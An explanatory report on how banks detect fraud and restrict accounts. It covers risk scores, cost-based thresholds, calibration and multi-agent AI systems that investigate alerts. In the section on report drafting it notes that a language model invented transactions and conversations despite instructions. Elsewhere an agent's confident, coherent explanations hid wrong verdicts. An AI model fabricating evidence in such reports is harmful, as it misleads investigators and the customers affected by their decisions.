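# Autonomous fraud-detection agents in banking: restricting accounts and contacting customers without human review

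## What banks do when they suspect fraud

Banks monitor payments, logins and changes to customers' details for signs of fraud, mostly with software. When the software detects something suspicious, it raises an alert. The bank can then allow the payment, question the customer, or impose a restriction, meaning any limit it puts on an account because it suspects fraud. Restrictions range from refusing a single card payment to closing the account. The bank may wrongly treat a legitimate payment or customer as fraudulent (a false positive) or let a real fraud through (a false negative).

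Banks have long used automatic declines and blocks. AI agents are a newer possibility. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools such as databases or messaging systems. In principle, it could investigate an alert, lock the account and write to the customer with no employee involved. There is much less public evidence on agents that restrict accounts on their own than on older systems. FedPayments Improvement's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI*, an overview from a Federal Reserve programme, describes agents only as assistants to human fraud analysts. An overview can't rule out more autonomous uses, but a story about AI freezing accounts may well concern the older technology.

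### Takeovers, scams and mule accounts

The right response depends on who is moving the money. In an account takeover, a criminal gains control of a customer's account. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes how this usually happens. Some criminals pose as bank staff, sometimes claiming there have been fraudulent transactions, and persuade the customer to give up a password and a one-time passcode. Others copy the bank's login page and buy search ads that lead customers to it. Once inside the account, the criminal often changes the password, which locks the owner out, and quickly wires the money to other accounts, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets.

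Stopping one payment does little against an account takeover. A single takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report of the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The bank therefore wants to shut the intruder out of the whole account until the real owner proves who they are, and the owner will normally welcome this. Verifying the owner's identity is the hard part, because a passcode sent by text is poor evidence when the criminal has just persuaded the owner to reveal one.

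In an authorised payment scam, which the British industry calls authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money. The customer uses their usual device and the correct password, and if the bank asks whether they made the payment, they can truthfully say yes. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them had not known it. Because confirming the customer's identity does not expose the scam, the bank has to delay the payment and persuade the customer to reconsider.

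How well persuasion works depends on the scam. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, distinguishes redirected payments from payments to a fraudulent payee. A house buyer makes a redirected payment if they mean to pay a solicitor but have received a criminal's account details. A check of the payee's name or an on-screen warning may catch this. Someone who puts savings into a fictitious fund is paying the intended recipient, and will probably continue despite any warning. Losses to fraudulent payees rose 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million, while redirected payments fell to just under a quarter of scam losses, from more than half in 2020. Scams with a fraudulent payee are also harder to detect because they often begin with small, ordinary-looking sums, and romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average.

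A mule account receives stolen money and passes it on, with or without its owner's knowledge. Here the suspect is the bank's own customer, and a call about the money might prompt a criminal to move it faster. The bank therefore wants to stop any money from leaving the account. British firms disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to UK Finance.

Some of those account holders will have been victims too. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received a fake email with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had the account frozen, then learned that its owner had fallen for a different scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the wire with the sending bank, which was able to recall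 it. Freezing the account was therefore right, even though its owner was arguably innocent.

Banks quoted in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) report that newer scams make it harder to distinguish authorised from unauthorised fraud, since it can be unclear when the victim lost control of the account. This feedback is anecdotal, but it matters for automation because software that matches the restriction to the type of fraud must first identify the type correctly.

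### The money at stake and the time to save it

British payment fraud losses came to £1.28 billion in 2025, according to UK Finance. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, and £576.4 million was authorised payment scams. The balance is shifting towards scams. In the first half of 2026, scam losses rose 22 per cent on a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell 2 per cent to £343.5 million, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). But losses from intrusion into online, telephone and mobile banking rose 15 per cent to £56.2 million, and cases rose 38 per cent, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), a summary of the same half-year data.

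Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to Qasim's *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*. The Record's *FBI* attributes $17.6 billion of that to fraud. Account takeover made up only $359.7 million of the American total, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts losses in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. These totals are hard to compare, partly because the British total covers losses that banks have confirmed, while the American total is based on complaints from the public.

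The European Banking Authority found that customers in the European Economic Area bore about 85 per cent of credit transfer fraud losses in 2024, mainly because of scams. British banks, however, have had to reimburse many scam victims up to £85,000 since October 2024, which gives them a direct financial reason to stop doubtful payments. LBC reported that victims in Britain got back 65 per cent of the money in the first half of 2026.

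UK Finance credits the industry with preventing £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take. Its report does not count the legitimate payments that the same controls stopped. There could be many, because fraud is rare. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at roughly one payment in 10,000.

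Banks take people out of the decision because payments move so quickly. Under European Union rules, an instant payment in euro must reach the payee's account within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer such payments since 9 October 2025. Both banks must complete their checks within those 10 seconds, which doesn't give an analyst time to read a case file. In the UK, the fast transfer system Faster Payments carried about 94 per cent of scam payments in 2025, and 80 per cent of the money, according to UK Finance.

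Stolen money is sometimes recoverable after it leaves an account. The FBI runs a rapid process for asking banks to freeze stolen funds, and in 2025 it secured $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents. The rate for fraud in general is probably lower than this 58 per cent, which covers only incidents in which the FBI started the process. American banks can also share customer and transaction data with one another, free from civil liability, under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, writes that this enables them to freeze accounts or stop transactions in real time.

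### From a declined payment to a closed account

Banks, newspapers and regulators use "block" and "freeze" loosely. The table gives each word one meaning, in rough order of severity.

| Restriction | What the bank stops | What the customer can still do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | One payment, at the moment of the attempt | Use the account as normal and pay another way | The money never leaves, so there is nothing to lift |
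| Hold | One payment or deposit, for a time | Use the rest of the account | The bank releases the money or refuses the payment |
| Block | A card, or the whole account | Use any other card or account that still works | The customer proves identity |
| Freeze | All the money in the account | Answer the bank's questions and send new income to another account | The bank lifts it |
| Closure | The account itself | Bank elsewhere, if another bank agrees | It is normally permanent |

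A block and a freeze differ more than the table shows. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial businesses, separates two reasons for acting in its guidance for firms, *Frozen accounts and blocked payments*. A bank may block a payment while it checks that the customer authorised it, which the customer can often confirm in a minute. Or it may freeze activity on the account while it checks whether someone is using the account for unlawful purposes, in which case it can rely much less on what the customer says.

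According to loveMONEY's *What to do if your bank account is frozen*, the bank may ask for proof of identity or evidence that certain transactions are valid, but it doesn't have to explain the freeze. The customer then has to guess which transactions to explain. The practical advice in *Why banks are freezing accounts*, by the British consumer group Which?, is mostly about managing without the frozen account. The article suggests having wages and other income paid into a new account, setting up regular payments again, and asking the benefits office whether it can recall money that has gone into the frozen one.

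Closing an account can affect the customer's dealings with other banks. It may leave a marker on the National Fraud Database, which is run by the British fraud-prevention body Cifas. loveMONEY's *Banks slated for closing accounts* warns that such a marker can make mortgages and other products harder to get, without the customer knowing that it exists. An ordinary closure does come with notice, and The Week's *What to do if you are 'debanked' as complaints soar* describes 2023 British plans to lengthen the notice period from two months to 90 days. Because a freeze comes without warning, it may well be worse than a closure for someone with rent due in a few days.

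### Rules, scores and agents

The oldest automated systems apply fixed rules. *AI fraud detection in banking*, an IBM explainer by Flinders, Smalley and Schneider, gives the example of an account from which nobody has ever withdrawn more than $100. If the customer tries to withdraw $200, the system will probably block the withdrawal. Such a rule is easy to understand, and the bank can say exactly why it acted. But the customer may simply need $200, and the amount alone doesn't show whether a withdrawal is fraudulent.

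Statistical models weigh many signals together. Developers train them on past transactions in which known frauds are marked, and the model learns which combinations of amount, frequency, location and past behaviour tended to go with fraud. It then gives each new payment a risk score. Other models need no marked examples and look for departures from normal behaviour, so they have some chance of catching a fraud that nobody has seen before. Graph analytics, a related technique, maps the links between people and accounts, which makes it useful for finding money mules. A score leads to a restriction only if the bank has set a threshold that triggers one. As with a rule, someone at the bank chooses the possible actions in advance and the software applies them.

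An AI agent differs from a scoring model because it picks its own next step. Suppose a scoring model raises an alert about a large transfer from a new phone. An agent might look up when the phone was registered, read the notes from the customer's last call, search for reports about the payee, and use what it finds to decide what to check next. It could then give an analyst a summary. If the bank allows it, the agent could also freeze the account and message the customer. These permissions are the bank's choice and don't depend on how capable the model is, so the same agent could assist analysts at one bank and restrict accounts at another.

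Banks add newer generations of fraud-detection tools to older ones rather than replacing them. FedPayments Improvement describes a hybrid in which rules, predictive models, graph analytics and generative AI run side by side, and expects generative AI to add to the existing tools. A customer whose account is locked has no way of knowing which tool was responsible, though this matters in any later dispute. The bank can state the reason for a rule-based lock in a sentence, but a model's score needs some interpretation, and the bank would have to reconstruct a whole chain of steps to explain an agent's decision.

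### What "without human review" can mean

A person can review a case before a restriction takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (later review). The phrase "without human review" could mean without prior review, without later review, or without either.

Bank staff may review a fraud decision before it takes effect, afterwards, or not at all. If software freezes an account at 2 a.m. and an analyst opens the file at 9 a.m., a mistaken freeze affects the customer for seven hours before anyone reviews it. At another bank, an analyst approves the freeze first but nobody looks at the case again, so nobody notices if the analyst was wrong or new evidence turns up. A declined card payment often gets neither kind of review. The software refuses the payment, the customer confirms by text message that it was genuine, and the second attempt succeeds without any employee knowing. That seems a good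 arrangement for a £20 payment, but it would be alarming for a freeze on someone's wages.

A single review can also come after one restriction and before another. When software holds a payment so that an analyst can look at it, the analyst reviews the hold after it has begun, but reviews any freeze that follows before it is imposed. A bank could therefore truthfully tell the public that a person approves every freeze, even if its software delays thousands of payments without prior human approval.

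Later review may also depend on the customer. People complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that a block was unnecessary and that they could easily have explained the payment if the bank had called. If employees review blocks only after a complaint, customers who don't know how to complain, or who give up, get no review.

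## How a risk score becomes a decision to act

### What goes into the score

A payment's risk score depends on the amount and the customer's past behaviour. The model may also use the time of day, the device, whether the customer has paid this person before, and the receiving account.

The rules of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, set out what a paying bank can see. In *PixSim*, Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) simulated the system and trained a scoring model on that information. It covers 90 days of the payer's history, the receiving account's age, how many payments that account has handled in the past year, and whether other institutions have reported it for fraud. Without the payment counts, the share of victims' money that the software refused to send or held for checking fell from 88 to 43 per cent. The effect at a real bank is probably smaller, because mule accounts are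 much easier to tell from ordinary accounts in the simulation than in reality.

A payment that looks ordinary can still be suspicious because of its links to others. Criminal rings often use one device with many stolen cards. In *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, Bourla (2026) combined each device's model, operating system, browser and screen resolution into a code, then counted how many earlier payments with the same code had proved fraudulent. This raised the share of ring fraud caught from 52.3 to 56.7 per cent, or 13 more payments out of 300. The gain was small mainly because most of a ring's payments go through before anyone has confirmed the first fraud.

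The score is typically a number between 0 and 1, and a bank can set several thresholds for it, perhaps a low one for a hold and a much higher one for a freeze. Lowering a threshold catches more fraud but also stops more legitimate customers, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, roughly the rate that the Central Bank of Ireland reported. That makes 1,000 frauds and 9,999,000 legitimate payments. If the bank's software catches 80 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legitimate payments, it raises 800 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

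The share of alerts that turn out to be fraud is the precision, and here it is 800 out of 10,799, or about 7 per cent. So more than nine in ten alerts concern a legitimate payment, although the software passes 99.9 per cent of legitimate payments without trouble. In general, with a fraud rate b, a share r of frauds caught and a false-positive rate f (the share of legitimate payments flagged):

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

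Catching more fraud barely improves precision. Even if the software caught all 1,000 frauds, precision would still be only 9 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent instead would raise it to 44 per cent. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, since software that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99 per cent of payments.

The formula also explains why published results can look much better than the imaginary bank's, since precision rises with the fraud rate. In *SAGE*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested fraud models on five datasets with fraud rates from 0.13 to 9.8 per cent. At a fraud rate of 3.5 per cent, the same software at the imaginary bank would have a precision of 97 per cent.

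The table compares recent test results. One comes from *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks that includes a fraud model. The last column applies the formula to a stream in which one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, assuming the other two rates stay the same. The test precision for Chen and colleagues also comes from the formula.

| Test | Fraud in the data | False-positive rate | Frauds caught | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
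|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourla, online shopping | 3.4% | 0.167% | 28% | 86% | 1.7% |
| *SecureBank*, cards | 0.17% | 0.0545% | 77% | 71% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues, cards | 0.17% | 0.01% (fixed) | 79% | 93% | 44% |
| Chen and colleagues, online shopping | 3.5% | 0.01% (fixed) | 38% | 99% | 27% |

None of these results was measured at a working bank. Chen and colleagues' card data cover two days in September 2013, and the *SecureBank* result is based on only 31 false positives. The two online shopping tests use the same dataset but split it differently. Chen and colleagues divided the payments at random, so their model could train on payments made after the ones it was tested on. Bourla trained on earlier payments and tested on later ones, which is closer to how a bank would use a model. Bourla also removed locations and personal identifiers, so the different split probably doesn't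 explain the whole gap between the results.

Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Pix at its real fraud rate rather than an inflated one. In their best-performing setup, about 6 per cent of alerts were correct, close to the share at the imaginary bank.

A bank can get high precision from a weak model if it accepts missing nearly all the cases it is looking for. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) set a threshold intended to make 90 per cent of alerts correct, in data where about 0.12 per cent of transactions were laundering. One model, a random forest, was correct in 89 per cent of its alerts on the test data but found only 3.3 per cent of the laundering cases.

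Companies that sell fraud detection also publish figures, but these are hard to use. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) repeats PayPal's claim of a false-positive rate below 5 per cent and Mastercard's claim that its clients see 30 per cent fewer false declines. A rate of 5 per cent of all legitimate payments would give the imaginary bank about 500,000 false alerts a day, but PayPal may well mean something else, or its actual rate may be far lower. Mastercard's figure is a reduction from an unstated starting rate.

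### When a restriction is worth its cost

An alert with low precision can still be useful. Briefly holding 13 payments may be justified if it stops one large theft, while freezing 13 accounts probably isn't. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for making this comparison, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost in each case.

Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss that a restriction would avert, and C the cost of restricting a legitimate customer. If the bank does nothing, the expected cost is p·L. If it restricts, the expected cost is (1 − p)·C, because the harm arises only when the customer is innocent. The bank should restrict when

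p·L > (1 − p)·C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

If a suspected fraud involves £500 and a mistaken hold costs £20, the bank should hold the payment when the probability of fraud is above 20/520, or 3.8 per cent. If a mistaken freeze costs £300, the threshold for a freeze is 300/800, or 37.5 per cent. A hold can therefore be right even when the payment is very probably legitimate.

At the imaginary bank, holding all 10,799 payments flagged in a day would avert £400,000 of fraud and cost legitimate customers about £200,000. Freezing all the accounts would avert the same amount of fraud at a cost of about £3 million.

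The threshold should also vary with the amount. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance plus a lost profit of 2 per cent of the amount. Approving a fraud costs the whole amount, and refusing one brings a further $20 benefit because it may prevent other frauds. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment when the probability of fraud is above 34 per cent, a $100 payment above 15 per cent and a $1,000 payment above 4 per cent. Because losses depend on the amount, the number of frauds caught is a poor measure of success. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) instead measures the share of stolen dollars that a model catches within a fixed number of alerts.

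The threshold depends heavily on C, the cost of refusing a legitimate payment, and researchers' assumptions about it differ widely. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that each refusal costs 50 reais plus 2 per cent of the amount. For a payment the size of the average Pix fraud, 1,975 reais, that implies a threshold of about 4 per cent. Bourla, following a trade body for online merchants, assumes that one false decline costs as much as 13 missed frauds, because the customer may never come back. That implies a threshold of 13/14, or 93 per cent.

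With that weighting, Bourla's model did more harm than good at its normal setting, despite a precision of 86 per cent. Its errors were equivalent to 5,393 missed frauds, compared with 4,064 with no model. A much stricter threshold reduced the figure to 3,977, but the model then caught only 230 of the 4,064 frauds. A bank can't really know whether its software is helping unless it has measured how much false positives harm its customers.

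### What a restriction actually saves

The calculation assumes that a restriction saves the whole £500, which is often untrue. A scam victim may insist on sending the money once the hold ends. If six in ten do, a hold saves £200 on average and its threshold rises from 3.8 to 9.1 per cent. L is also smaller if the bank could have recovered the money later. This makes little difference on Pix, where the official recovery process returned only 9 per cent of the disputed money it covered in 2025.

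In an account takeover, L may be much larger than the payment that raised the alert, because the criminal can go on to empty the account. A freeze may therefore save more than a hold. If both would save the same £500, the bank should never freeze the account, because a hold costs only £20. The 37.5 per cent threshold for a freeze applies only when the alternative is to do nothing.

A freeze is justified by the extra money it protects. Suppose a hold saves the £500 payment and a freeze also saves the remaining £4,500 in the account. The freeze costs an innocent customer £280 more than the hold, so freezing is better when the probability of takeover is above 280/4,780, or 5.9 per cent. A bank that uses one fixed threshold will freeze too rarely in cases like this and too often when accounts were never in danger of being emptied.

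### When a score of 0.99 means 1 per cent

The cost rule requires a probability, but many fraud scores aren't probabilities. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often fraud occurs, so that about 4 per cent of payments with a score of 0.04 are fraudulent. A model can rank payments very well from least to most suspicious and still be badly calibrated.

*SecureBank* warns against reading its model's threshold as a probability of fraud. The model flagged payments scoring above about 0.9991, and 31 of the 107 flagged payments were legitimate. If the score were a calibrated probability, almost all of the flagged payments would have been fraudulent.

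One common cause is the way developers deal with the rarity of fraud. They may add artificial frauds to the training data, or count each real one many times. This can help a model detect fraud, but it also inflates the scores. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one fraud rate to another. If a model trained on data that is half fraud gives a payment a score of 0.99, and the real fraud rate is one in 10,000, the corrected probability is about 1 per cent, which isn't enough to justify even the £20 hold.

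Chen and colleagues built a system that uses AI agents to write and improve fraud-detection models. Its first model for the online shopping data gave each fraud about 28 times the weight of a legitimate payment and used a threshold of 0.5. Only 34 per cent of its alerts were correct. The system diagnosed the problem, reduced the weight and raised the threshold, and the share of correct alerts rose to 63 per cent. It also added new inputs and made the model larger, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reweighting alone.

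Elkan advises training on the data as they are and factoring in the costs afterwards, when making the decision. If a model ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, a bank can instead choose a threshold by testing several on past cases.

Poor scores are especially dangerous when software acts on them automatically. Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to their model's scores, and at the highest noise level many payments received the maximum score. A rule that refused the highest-scoring payments then refused all of these, including about 423,000 legitimate ones in 20 days. The total cost of the rule, including fraud losses and the assumed harm to customers, was ten times that of letting every payment through. With the original scores, the same rule had the lowest total cost of those tested.

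There is little evidence on whether language models do better. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation, and none reported any test of calibration. The review covers few bank systems because banks publish little about them, so some banks may have run such tests privately. Still, if an AI agent reports that it is 90 per cent sure an account has been taken over, the bank shouldn't use that figure in the cost rule until it has checked how often such statements are right.

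### Whose losses the bank counts

So far L and C have included everyone's costs. A bank has a reason to count only its own, and most of the harm from a mistaken freeze falls on the customer, who may miss a rent payment. Suppose the bank bears £30 of the £300 cost, in staff time and lost business. The table shows how the threshold for a freeze then depends on who pays for the fraud. The alternative to a freeze is still to do nothing, and all the amounts are illustrative.

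| Costs counted | L | C | Threshold for a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | £500 | £300 | 37.5% |
| The bank's, if it refunds the whole loss | £500 | £30 | 5.7% |
| The bank's, if it refunds half | £250 | £30 | 10.7% |
| The bank's, if it refunds nothing but spends £25 on the complaint | £25 | £30 | 54.5% |

A bank that must refund the loss sets the threshold too low. At a threshold of 5.7 per cent, it would freeze some accounts whose owners are about 94 per cent likely to be innocent. A bank that refunds nothing sets the threshold too high and lets too much fraud through. Making banks refund victims corrects this second problem, but it doesn't make them count the customer's share of C.

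Before October 2024, refunds for authorised push payment (APP) scams in Britain depended largely on a voluntary code. In 2023, banks that had signed the code refunded 68 per cent of the money lost, while other banks refunded 17 per cent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator. Under the compulsory scheme that replaced the code, the sending and receiving banks each pay half of each refund. This gave receiving banks a new reason to look for mule accounts among their own customers.

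Frontier Economics found that the refunded share of losses rose from 54 to 65 per cent, and the value of scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. Banks said the new rules were an important reason they strengthened their controls. Scams fell most at the firms that had the highest rates before the rules, which fits the incentive argument, although unusually high rates often fall anyway. The rules applied to all firms at once, so there was no comparison group.

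The fall doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in scam losses that UK Finance reported, because Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened, while UK Finance counts them when the bank closes the claim. Someone who put money into a fake investment in 2023 might not report it until 2025. The evaluation covers only the first year of the rules, so it can't show whether the increase reported for early 2026 is also due to timing.

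The bank's L now depends on the details of the rules. The PSR (2026) reports that in the first 18 months banks refunded 88 per cent of the money lost in cases covered by its data, and rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had been careless. But a bank may deduct up to £100 from each refund, so it might pay nothing for a £90 scam. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are generally outside the rules, so a bank that cared only about refunds would largely ignore them. Banks evidently consider more than the cost of refunds, however, because one told Frontier Economics that it had recently put limits on cryptocurrency payments.

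The evidence is weaker for the second half of the argument, that banks will now impose restrictions too readily. Firms reported holding more payments, freezing suspected mule accounts and closing some of them. One said it had since begun resolving holds faster and stopping fewer genuine payments. Frontier Economics judged the risk of customers losing access to banking to be limited, but it relied partly on large banks' own assurances.

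It also concluded that the benefits of the rules exceeded the costs. It compared the £73 million fall in scams with £44 million to £56 million of extra spending by banks, but left out the cost of delaying legitimate payments and wrongly freezing accounts. The margin is at least £17 million a year, so if each mistaken freeze cost £300, about 57,000 a year would cancel it out. Nobody has published the actual number of mistaken freezes.

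### What the bank never finds out

A bank has to know which past payments were fraudulent to calibrate a model or measure its errors, but it often finds out late. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that an investigation can take minutes or days, and that outside reports of fraud can take days or weeks to arrive. Until then, the bank's records show a missed fraud as a legitimate payment.

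Delays in confirming fraud limit even a good system. Bourla simulated ten institutions that shared device codes. When confirmation took one day, 78 per cent of fraud rings' payments took place before any institution had confirmed fraud by the ring involved. When it took seven days, the figure was 89 per cent.

If a bank lets a fraud through, the victim will probably complain eventually, but when it refuses a payment, the money never moves and the bank usually gets no evidence of whether the payment was fraudulent. For example, a model might wrongly flag students who pay deposits to landlords abroad. If the bank refuses the payments, records them as fraud and trains the next model on those records, the new model will be even more likely to flag such students, and it will look accurate when the bank checks it against its own records.

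*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reproduced this effect in an experiment designed to imitate a real fraud system. A team whose data counted every refused case as fraud would have believed its false-positive rate was 5 per cent, when the true rate was much higher. A bank's published false-positive rate could have the same flaw unless the bank explains how it established which refused payments were legitimate.

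Customers can supply some of the missing answers by confirming that a payment was theirs. This works fairly well for stolen cards, but scam victims will also say yes because they made the payment themselves. Disputes are an imperfect guide too. On Pix in 2025, customers contested 0.030 per cent of payments, while institutions accepted only 0.0056 per cent of all payments as fraud. The fraud rate and the measured precision of any model therefore differ fivefold depending on which figure a bank uses.

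A more reliable method is to let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and see which turn out to be fraudulent. The imaginary bank could release 1 per cent of its alerts, about 108 a day. Around eight would be frauds, costing £4,000 in all, and the other 100 would be legitimate payments that the bank had wrongly flagged. But the bank would knowingly allow some customers to be robbed, so it would surely have to refund them in full. Releasing a payment that could take someone's life savings would also be hard to defend.

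Correct answers go out of date because criminals change their methods and the amount of fraud rises and falls. Bourla's system continually adjusts its threshold to keep the share of legitimate payments flagged near a chosen level. This prevents a sudden surge in false alerts, but the chosen level may no longer make sense. If fraud became five times as common, a payment that previously had a 1 per cent probability of fraud would have a probability of nearly 5 per cent, and the £20 hold would become worthwhile.

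Zeimarani and colleagues simulated such a surge while keeping the model's settings and the number of staff fixed. Their best rule had stopped 57 per cent of victims' money before it left the account. During the surge, no rule stopped more than 16 per cent.

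## How groups of AI agents investigate an alert

A risk score can show that a payment is unusual, but the bank still has to find out why. That takes time, and banks usually have far more suspicious cases than their analysts can study. At OCBC, a bank in Singapore, software scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week for signs that the customer is a money mule, but analysts can investigate only about 100 of them, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

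AI agents could investigate many more alerts. Some designs use a single agent, while others use a multi-agent system, in which agents with separate tasks pass work to one another, usually directed by one agent called the orchestrator.

### From alert to verdict

*FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most detailed public examples, a "fraud analyst assistant" for suspicious card payments. When a bank's software raises an alert about a $900 online purchase, for example, the orchestrator uses the transaction number to look up the payment in the database. It then plans a first step, such as comparing the purchase with the cardholder's past spending.

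The orchestrator gathers the information by writing a short program, which a code tool runs in an isolated environment. If the program fails, the orchestrator rewrites it and tries again. The program might collect the cardholder's payments from the past year and plot them on a chart. A vision agent then examines the chart for patterns and anomalies and describes them in words.

The orchestrator compares this description with the evidence it already has. It then either plans another step, such as looking at the merchant's other sales, or ends the investigation. At the end, a report agent writes up every step and picks out the evidence it rates as most important. A detective agent reads the report and decides whether the payment was fraudulent. Shuster and colleagues leave interviewing the customer to the bank's staff.

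Agents can have trouble ending an investigation. *HESP* (2026), a study of agents that investigate IT security alerts, tested a small language model that could either run another query or give its verdict. It chose another query in all 3,389 decisions, even when the evidence was overwhelming and no permitted query was left. The study solves this with a separate controller that can end the investigation. The FAA's larger model stopped on its own, but a bank would still want to limit the number of steps, because each one lengthens the wait for a customer whose payment is on hold.

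### What 500 investigations showed

Shuster and colleagues tested the FAA on 500 payments, half of them fraudulent, using two synthetic datasets. It caught 98.4 per cent of the frauds in one dataset and 99.2 per cent in the other, with precision of 97.6 and 98.8 per cent. Because half the payments were fraudulent, these figures imply false-positive rates of about 2.4 and 1.2 per cent.

The investigation helped. Given only the details of single payments, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged 29 of 50 cases correctly and caught six of the 25 frauds. But the synthetic frauds may be easy to find once software examines the surrounding payments. In earlier research on one of the datasets, a conventional model caught 99.8 per cent of frauds with a precision of 99.9 per cent, slightly better than the FAA, although that model, unlike the FAA, had been trained on the data.

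An investigation took about six steps on average in one dataset and seven in the other, and roughly four in five steps produced evidence that supported the verdict. Each investigation used between 210,000 and 255,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The vision agent used nearly half of them. Without this agent, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 2 to 2.8 per cent in one dataset and from 1 to 2.2 per cent in the other.

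The researchers also had a language model rate the quality of the evidence. It rated all of the evidence as relevant, 71 to 72 per cent as having a strong effect on the level of suspicion, and 65 to 76 per cent as adding something new. Because these ratings came from a model, they don't show whether a fraud analyst would find the reports useful.

### Agents that draft reports and interview victims

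Two other systems use groups of agents for less urgent work. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) automates the first draft of a suspicious activity report, which American financial institutions must normally file with the authorities within 30 days of detecting the activity. The paper cites an official estimate that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 minutes and more than five hours.

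Naik and colleagues first used a single language model to write the reports. It did reasonably well on simple cases, but on complicated ones it invented transactions and conversations despite instructions to add nothing, and the time investigators spent on corrections cancelled out the time saved.

In Co-Investigator AI, conventional models suggest which types of crime may be involved, and a planning agent starts specialist agents to look for the relevant signs, such as a burst of payments or a login from an unexpected place. One agent writes the draft, and another checks it against the specialists' findings and the original data. A human investigator then edits the draft.

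Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts. They gave an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for time saved. The paper converts the second rating to a percentage and describes it as a time saving of around 61 per cent, but the rating is only a score close to the middle of the scale. The actual saving could be much smaller or larger.

*CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gathers information about scams on Google Pay in India. One agent interviews users who report fraud, and another turns the transcript into a record of whether there was a scam and what type it was. Human reviewers and conventional fraud models then use these records.

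Reviewers checked 3,000 live conversations. The system's findings matched theirs on whether the user had been scammed in 83.8 per cent of cases, and on the type of scam in 75.1 per cent. Jaipuria and colleagues also report a 21 per cent improvement in the share of scams detected, but this figure is a projection from a partial launch.

An error rate of about one in six is tolerable when the records are one signal among many. It would be much worse if a record led directly to a restriction, because the restricted customer would be the recipient of the money, who took no part in the interview. Jaipuria and colleagues mention direct enforcement, based on high-confidence findings, as a future possibility.

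### Does the agent improve on the score?

A bank already has a risk score when an investigation begins, so an agent is useful only if its verdict is better than the score alone. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on simulated mobile-money transactions. A conventional model scored the transactions, and an agent investigated 60 with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up each transaction's score, the main reasons for that score, the accounts involved, and similar past cases. It could answer "fraud" or "not fraud", or pass the case to a person.

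The agent was right in 39 cases, and a simple rule that treated every score of 0.5 or above as fraud was right in 43. The agent and the rule disagreed in eight cases, and the agent was wrong in six of those. The agent never passed a case to a person.

One of the six was a large fraudulent withdrawal to an account that had started with a zero balance and had received money from nine different senders. The model gave it a score of 0.677. The agent called this score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it cleared the payment because the most similar legitimate case in its records was a closer match than the most similar fraud.

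Eight disagreements are too few to prove that the agent makes decisions worse. If its changes were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29 per cent of the time. But the study gives no reason to think that the agent helped. The agent's written explanations were coherent even when its verdict was wrong, so an employee could not detect its mistakes by judging how sensible the explanations sounded.

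In all eight disagreements, the agent cleared a payment that the model had classified as fraudulent. This agent would therefore have let more fraud through. Another agent might restrict more innocent customers instead, so a bank needs to count the two kinds of error separately.

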